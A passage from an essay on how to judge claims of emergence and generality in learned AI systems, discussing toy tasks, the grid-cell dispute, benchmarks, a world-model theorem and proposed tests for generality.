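1. It constructs a feature, such as "the cup is in my hand".
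2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
3. It learns an *option*, a way of behaving that achieves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of what the option leads to and how long it takes.
5. It plans with whole options, such as fetching the cup and then filling it, instead of single movements.

This would supply the kind of planning that Javed says is missing. It is also much more structured than a language model. Its designers chose the division into features, subtasks, models and a planner, and the agent learns the contents of each. Shibata would presumably want even that division to emerge through learning.

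The 20-watt power target is far off. Javed admits that just storing a trillion weights in today's memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton estimates that computers improve a hundredfold in ten years, so the agent would have to run on 2,000 watts now to reach 20 by then. Javed believes they can already get below 2,000 watts with the right algorithms, but they have not demonstrated it.

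Neither Constantin nor Nichols gives a figure for the lab's funding, and Javed plans to start with a handful of people. The lab's first research post compares a learning method called NetworkIDBD with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which tests one component and is far from testing a complete agent. Javed warns that results on the new path will almost certainly get worse before they get better, and says this is why the big companies can't follow it. He may be right, but then no one will be able to tell from poor early results whether the idea is wrong.

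## What success on a toy task can show

Success on a toy task proves that something can happen under the conditions of the experiment. Shibata and Goto's capture agent shows that a network can learn from reward to catch an object that has vanished, at least when the object and the agent have separate sets of signals and "capture" is one of the available actions. That one agent would refute a claim that no network could do this without a built-in method of prediction.

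Success on a toy task proves little beyond the fact that the method can learn that task. A harder version might need too many trials for the same method to work. An agent that learned ten such abilities might lose some of them while learning the others. The success also doesn't rule out other approaches, since engineers had already built ball-catching robots out of separate modules.

Failures on toy tasks have the same limits. The failure to train the stacked modules refutes the claim that end-to-end training always works if each part is easy to learn. But it was a poor guide to deep networks in general, which engineers were already training successfully with better components. The parity theorem is more general, because it covers every network that gradient descent can train, but it concerns only one peculiar family of problems.

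Researchers can generalise a toy result to a larger case if they know what caused it and the same cause is present there. In the line-counting task, the network got almost no useful signal until nearly all of its intermediate answers were right. Any task with that property should cause similar trouble, whatever its size. Without such an explanation, both supporters and critics of end-to-end learning are guessing when they generalise from a small experiment.

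### Programs named after what they should do

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about what he called wishful mnemonics. A programmer writes a procedure, names it UNDERSTAND, and soon believes that the program understands. McDermott suggested calling the procedure G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it did some part of understanding. He thought the name of the General Problem Solver, a famous 1950s program, had caused needless excitement, and that "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been more honest.

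Shibata named functions after seeing what trained networks did, which is better than naming them in advance, but the names can still imply more ability than the networks have. The capture agent's network did predict, but only for one kind of object and one purpose. A person who can predict where a ball will go can also dodge it or tell somebody else where to stand. The experiment didn't test whether the network's activity could serve any other purpose.

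"Attention" is used even more loosely. In Shibata's experiment, it meant that an earlier image determined which part of a pattern the network classified. Psychologists also use the word for staying on a task despite distractions, and for noticing a sudden noise. A transformer's "attention mechanism" is a weighted average of stored information, with weights that depend on how well each stored item matches what the network is currently processing. These meanings are related, but evidence of attention in one sense is not evidence of it in the others.

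Shibata's colour experiment shows how to justify describing what a network has learned as "colour constancy". He and Kurizaki also tested that ability on a second task, where the network would probably have failed if it had only learned some trick for moving objects to the right place.

McDermott's advice applies to critics too. "Mere imitation" and "just statistics" are also labels, and they imply limits that somebody has to demonstrate.

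### From the blocks world to the everyday world

Around 1970, researchers at MIT built programs for micro-worlds, artificial settings small enough for a program to include every relevant fact. The best known was Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which controlled a simulated robot arm above a table of coloured blocks and pyramids. It could carry out a typed request to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into a box. It could also answer questions about its actions and work out what a word like "it" referred to. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led the laboratory, hoped that researchers could gradually enlarge such worlds and join them together.

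The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do* that this would not work, because a micro-world is not a small piece of the everyday world. SHRDLU could keep track of which blocks the user owned but, as Herbert Simon had pointed out, only by checking whether a block carried the tag "owned". Understanding ownership means knowing about buying, lending, stealing and giving, which in turn involve other parts of life. Adding more blocks would not have helped SHRDLU understand ownership. Nobody managed to extend the program into ordinary life, and Winograd later became a critic of the approach.

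Dreyfus called this mistake the first-step fallacy and credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. A first success counts as progress towards a distant goal only if the steps in between are of a similar kind. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared the mistake to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon.

The same objection can be raised against Shibata's experiments, but he has a better answer than Winograd had. To enlarge SHRDLU's world, a person had to write new rules for every new kind of thing, whereas a learning system can run the same procedure on a larger world, with more data and a bigger network. Language models developed more or less this way, from small networks that predicted text badly to large ones with very broad abilities. So some first steps do lead to much broader abilities, and the fallacy is assuming that a particular one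 will.

Critics have made the opposite mistake. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved that simple networks with a single layer of adjustable weights could not compute certain functions, including parity, unless some of their units received the whole input. The proofs were correct, but Minsky and Papert also judged intuitively that extending such networks to many layers would be sterile, and they were wrong about that.

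A series of measurements is a better guide than a single success or failure. If a researcher trains the same system on versions of a task with two, four, eight and sixteen steps, the results show how quickly the amount of training needed rises. Even then, the trend describes only the system tested, as with the steep increase in Glasmachers's stacked modules.

### Grid cells that emerged, with help

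The best-documented dispute over what emerged in a trained network concerns grid cells. These are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in navigation. As a rat walks around a room, each grid cell fires at many places that form a lattice of equilateral triangles. The cells belong to a handful of modules. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. There is good evidence that grid cells help with path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements.

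Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a recurrent network to do path integration from the velocity of a simulated rat in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. At every step, training supplied the correct output: the activity of simulated place cells, which fire around particular locations, and head-direction cells, which signal which way the head is pointing. Although training did not require grid-like patterns, 129 of the 512 units in one layer, about 25%, developed them. The average was 23% over 100 retrainings. Google DeepMind (2018) described the units as "strikingly similar" to biological grid cells.

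Banino and colleagues then built the network into an agent that learned from reward to find goals. The agent reached them more often than an expert human player in mazes with several rooms, and it took shortcuts as soon as they opened. They concluded that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks for *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, varying the type of network, the training method and the form of the correct outputs. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres. Very few developed grids, although the researchers counted a network as a possible success if even one unit passed a threshold for grid-likeness.

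Grids depended almost entirely on an unusual choice of target. In the successful networks, each simulated place cell was active around its own location and suppressed in a ring around that. One can make such a target by subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one:

target = narrow bump − wide bump

This puts a preferred spacing into the training data. Any smooth pattern is a sum of ripples of different wavelengths. In a plain bump, the longest ripples are the strongest. If the wide bump has twice the width of the narrow one and the same total weight, subtracting it cancels the longest ripples. The strength of the others depends on their frequency, *k*:

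| Frequency *k* | Plain bump | Narrow bump − wide bump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Ripples of a middle wavelength are now the strongest, so a network that has to reproduce many such targets efficiently will tend to use them. Three sets of these ripples, crossing at 60 degrees, make a triangular lattice. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the width of the target set the spacing of the grid, so whoever chose the width had in effect chosen the spacing. Each network also developed only one module. Real place cells vary in size and often fire in several places. When the researchers gave the targets this variety, the networks still tracked position well, but the grids disappeared.

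In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) defended a link between path integration and grids but agreed with part of the criticism. They found that the units in Banino's network were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Their own networks developed clean triangular lattices when the targets had the suppressed ring and the units' activity could not be negative. Switching off the most grid-like units badly damaged the network's estimate of position, while switching off the least grid-like ones did little harm.

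However, Sorscher and colleagues got the same lattices from a network that did no path integration at all and only re-encoded the activity of place cells. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, took this as confirmation that the grids came from the targets and not from the task. They also examined new code from Sorscher's group that produced square lattices from plain bumps. It relied on dropout, a technique that randomly silences units during training. With less dropout the lattices vanished, but the network tracked position just as well. (Banino and colleagues had reported in 2018 that grids did not form without dropout or something similar, so this dependence was not a secret, though their conclusion gave it little weight.)

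According to a review by Dorrell and Whittington (2026), *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, path integration partly explains grid cells. Models that only encode position efficiently can produce triangular lattices, but the lattices point in different directions. Adding path integration lines them up, as in the brain. To produce several modules, a model also needs pressure to distinguish many places with few neurons, and biological limits such as low activity that never goes below zero. Some trained networks have grid cells like the brain's but don't need them for the task. They track position with a different set of cells, whose activity forms bands.

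To test a claim of emergence, researchers need to know which of the designer's choices the result depends on. Retraining one network 100 times shows only that the result doesn't depend on a lucky start, while training 11,000 networks of different designs shows which choices matter. Shibata's functions would need the same kind of test. Researchers could vary the reward, the starting weights and the arrangement of the inputs, and report how often each function still formed. The navigation abilities of Banino's agent are still evidence for the method, even if its grid cells are not.

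### From a score to a method

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, doubt that a test of many abilities is safer than a single toy task. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing systems. Their title comes from a children's book in which the *Sesame Street* character Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms hold odd assortments of objects, and a door marked "everything else" leads outside.

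Raji and colleagues argue that influential image and language benchmarks resemble this museum. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, contain whatever their makers could conveniently collect, yet researchers treated high scores as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. No finite collection can represent "everything", and nobody had shown that these tasks were a good sample. They recommend using benchmarks for specific, stated purposes, alongside other methods such as analysing errors and testing systems on deliberately difficult cases.

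Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, makes a more basic objection. A general intelligence would pass the test, but a system that passes isn't necessarily generally intelligent. Inferring that it is would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent. One of Roitblat's examples is the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed. One program might try every arrangement and find that none works. Another might use the fact that each domino covers one black and one white square. The missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. Both programs give the right answer, but only the second has a method that works immediately for a board of any size.

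Roitblat lists many things that people contribute to current models, including the training data, the network's structure and the prompt. He says the machine only adjusts its weights, and compares praising the model to praising a marathon runner who drove almost to the finish and walked the last few feet.

The logical point is right, and agents that watch the opponent's paddle in Pong illustrate it well. But Roitblat goes too far in claiming that benchmarks can't help us work out how a system succeeds. Scientists regularly infer causes from effects by finding cases where rival explanations predict different results. A much larger board would distinguish his two programs, because the one that tries everything would never finish. The list of contributions also doesn't support the marathon comparison, since "adjusting the weights" is a short name for the process by which a language model learns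 all its chemistry. Roitblat also argued that models could only report known solutions to problems that need insight, but their new mathematical proofs are strong evidence against this.

### When behaviour does reveal a model of the world

The strongest reply to this kind of scepticism is a theorem from Google DeepMind. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its behaviour alone contains an accurate model of its environment. A model here means the probability that each action in each situation leads to each possible next situation.

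In the proof, a questioner offers the agent choices between goals. Suppose a button opens a door with some unknown probability. The agent has to press it 100 times, and can aim for the door to open either at most 60 times or more than 60 times. It commits to one goal with its first move, left or right. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. The questioner then repeats the offer with other numbers. If the agent picks "more than" for every number up to 69 and "at most" from 70 onwards, the door must open about 70% of the time. The questioner can reconstruct the whole model by asking such questions about every action in every situation, without looking inside the agent.

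If the true probability is *p*, the error is limited by:

error ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here *n* is the largest number of stages in a goal the agent can handle. The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent can fall short of the best possible chance of success. Handling longer goals requires a more accurate model. For *p* = 0.7 and an agent that never falls short, goals of 101 stages give the probability to within about 0.065, while goals of two stages give it only to within 0.65, which barely narrows it down.

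The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of situations, in which the agent can get from any situation to any other, the rules never change and the agent sees everything relevant. The agent must also do reasonably well on every goal that the questioner uses. Richens and colleagues tested what happens when this last condition fails, in a random world of 20 situations and five actions. Their agent failed some goals completely, but they could still recover a good model as long as it did well on average. (This experiment is a toy task too, and shows only that the condition can sometimes be relaxed.)

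Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that see only part of the world and to agents that act partly at random, provided the random ones have a failure rate below one half. Cifuentes also showed that a smaller set of goals is enough, so the agent does not need to be as general.

Narrow tasks don't meet the theorem's main condition. The capture agent had one goal, so nobody could offer it a choice between goals, and its behaviour would have been equally good in many worlds with different probabilities. The same is true of an agent that only plays Pong. Richens and colleagues also proved that if all of an agent's goals concern the next moment, even perfect behaviour reveals nothing about these probabilities. Success on a single toy task therefore doesn't justify inferring a world model from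 behaviour alone, though researchers may still find one by examining the network.

The theorem also doesn't cover a world that changes. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a new environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one, because the agent must know what causes what. An agent might predict how two things change together without knowing which one causes the other. It would find out only when someone interfered with one of them, as Blüml and colleagues did when they made the opponent in Pong stand still.

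The theorem still counts against Brooks's suggestion that an agent can do without a model and use the world itself, at least for agents with many long-term goals. It also gives a reason to expect training on varied goals to produce something like prediction, since no agent can succeed at them all without the necessary information. But the proof applies to any capable agent, including one whose model an engineer wrote by hand, so it doesn't support the necessity claim. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find a capable agent. Richens and colleagues infer that training one is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world.

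McDermott's warning also applies to the term "world model". According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use it for anything from a predictor of the next state to a generator of realistic video, and its meaning "remains surprisingly ambiguous". Richens and colleagues proved that certain probabilities can be recovered from the agent's behavior, but they don't claim that the agent uses them to plan.

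### Are people general?

All of this assumes that "general" has a clear meaning, and people usually explain it by using humans as the example. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the convolutional network pioneer Yann LeCun, reject the comparison in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution made people good at a narrow set of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see which abilities they lack. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is bad at chess by an objective standard, because any modern chess program beats him easily.

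Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to this view in 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two men argued that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would do well in every possible environment. In their argument, a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

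One side is right that no finite system is good at everything, and the other is right that a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computation. Neither fact settles much about AI, because almost none of the "possible problems" interest anyone. The chess example is also weaker than it looks, because people wrote the program that beats Carlsen. People seem general in large part because they can build tools for tasks they are bad at.

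The dispute shows that anyone who claims that a system is general has to specify the range of tasks they mean. The range could be "any task that the XLand generator can produce" or, more vaguely, "as general as a person". Goldfeder and colleagues propose to measure how quickly a system learns new tasks instead of how many it can already do. This is sensible because a list of skills is never complete, whereas researchers can measure the time or data a system needs to learn an unfamiliar task, although they still have to choose which tasks to test.

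### Tests for a claim of generality

Researchers who say that a learned system is general should be able to show results on tests like these:

1. *One agent, with a range named in advance.* The same trained network should do all the tasks. If it may keep learning during the test, the researchers should say so, and allow the people or systems they compare it with to do the same.
2. *Tasks from outside the generator.* New arrangements of familiar parts are a useful start, but AdA's failure with the tool was more informative than its success on them.
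3. *Changes to a familiar task.* The changes should break possible shortcuts without making the task harder, as when the cars in Freeway stopped moving. The researchers also need the score on the unaltered task.
4. *Several abilities in one task.* An agent might have to remember an instruction, search for an object and predict where it will go, all in the same attempt. After the agent learns something new, the researchers should test its old skills again.
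5. *The price of a new skill.* This means the number of trials, demonstrations and hours of human work, and how fast they grow as tasks get harder. The cost of earlier training belongs in the account too, though many later skills can share it.
6. *Changes to the design.* The researchers should vary the reward, the network and the training targets, and report the designs that failed along with the one that worked.

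A small laboratory can't run all of these, but toy tasks are well suited to the last one, because researchers can train a network thousands of times when each run takes minutes. A large company may be able to afford only one full training run of its biggest model, so it can rarely learn which of its choices a new ability depended on.
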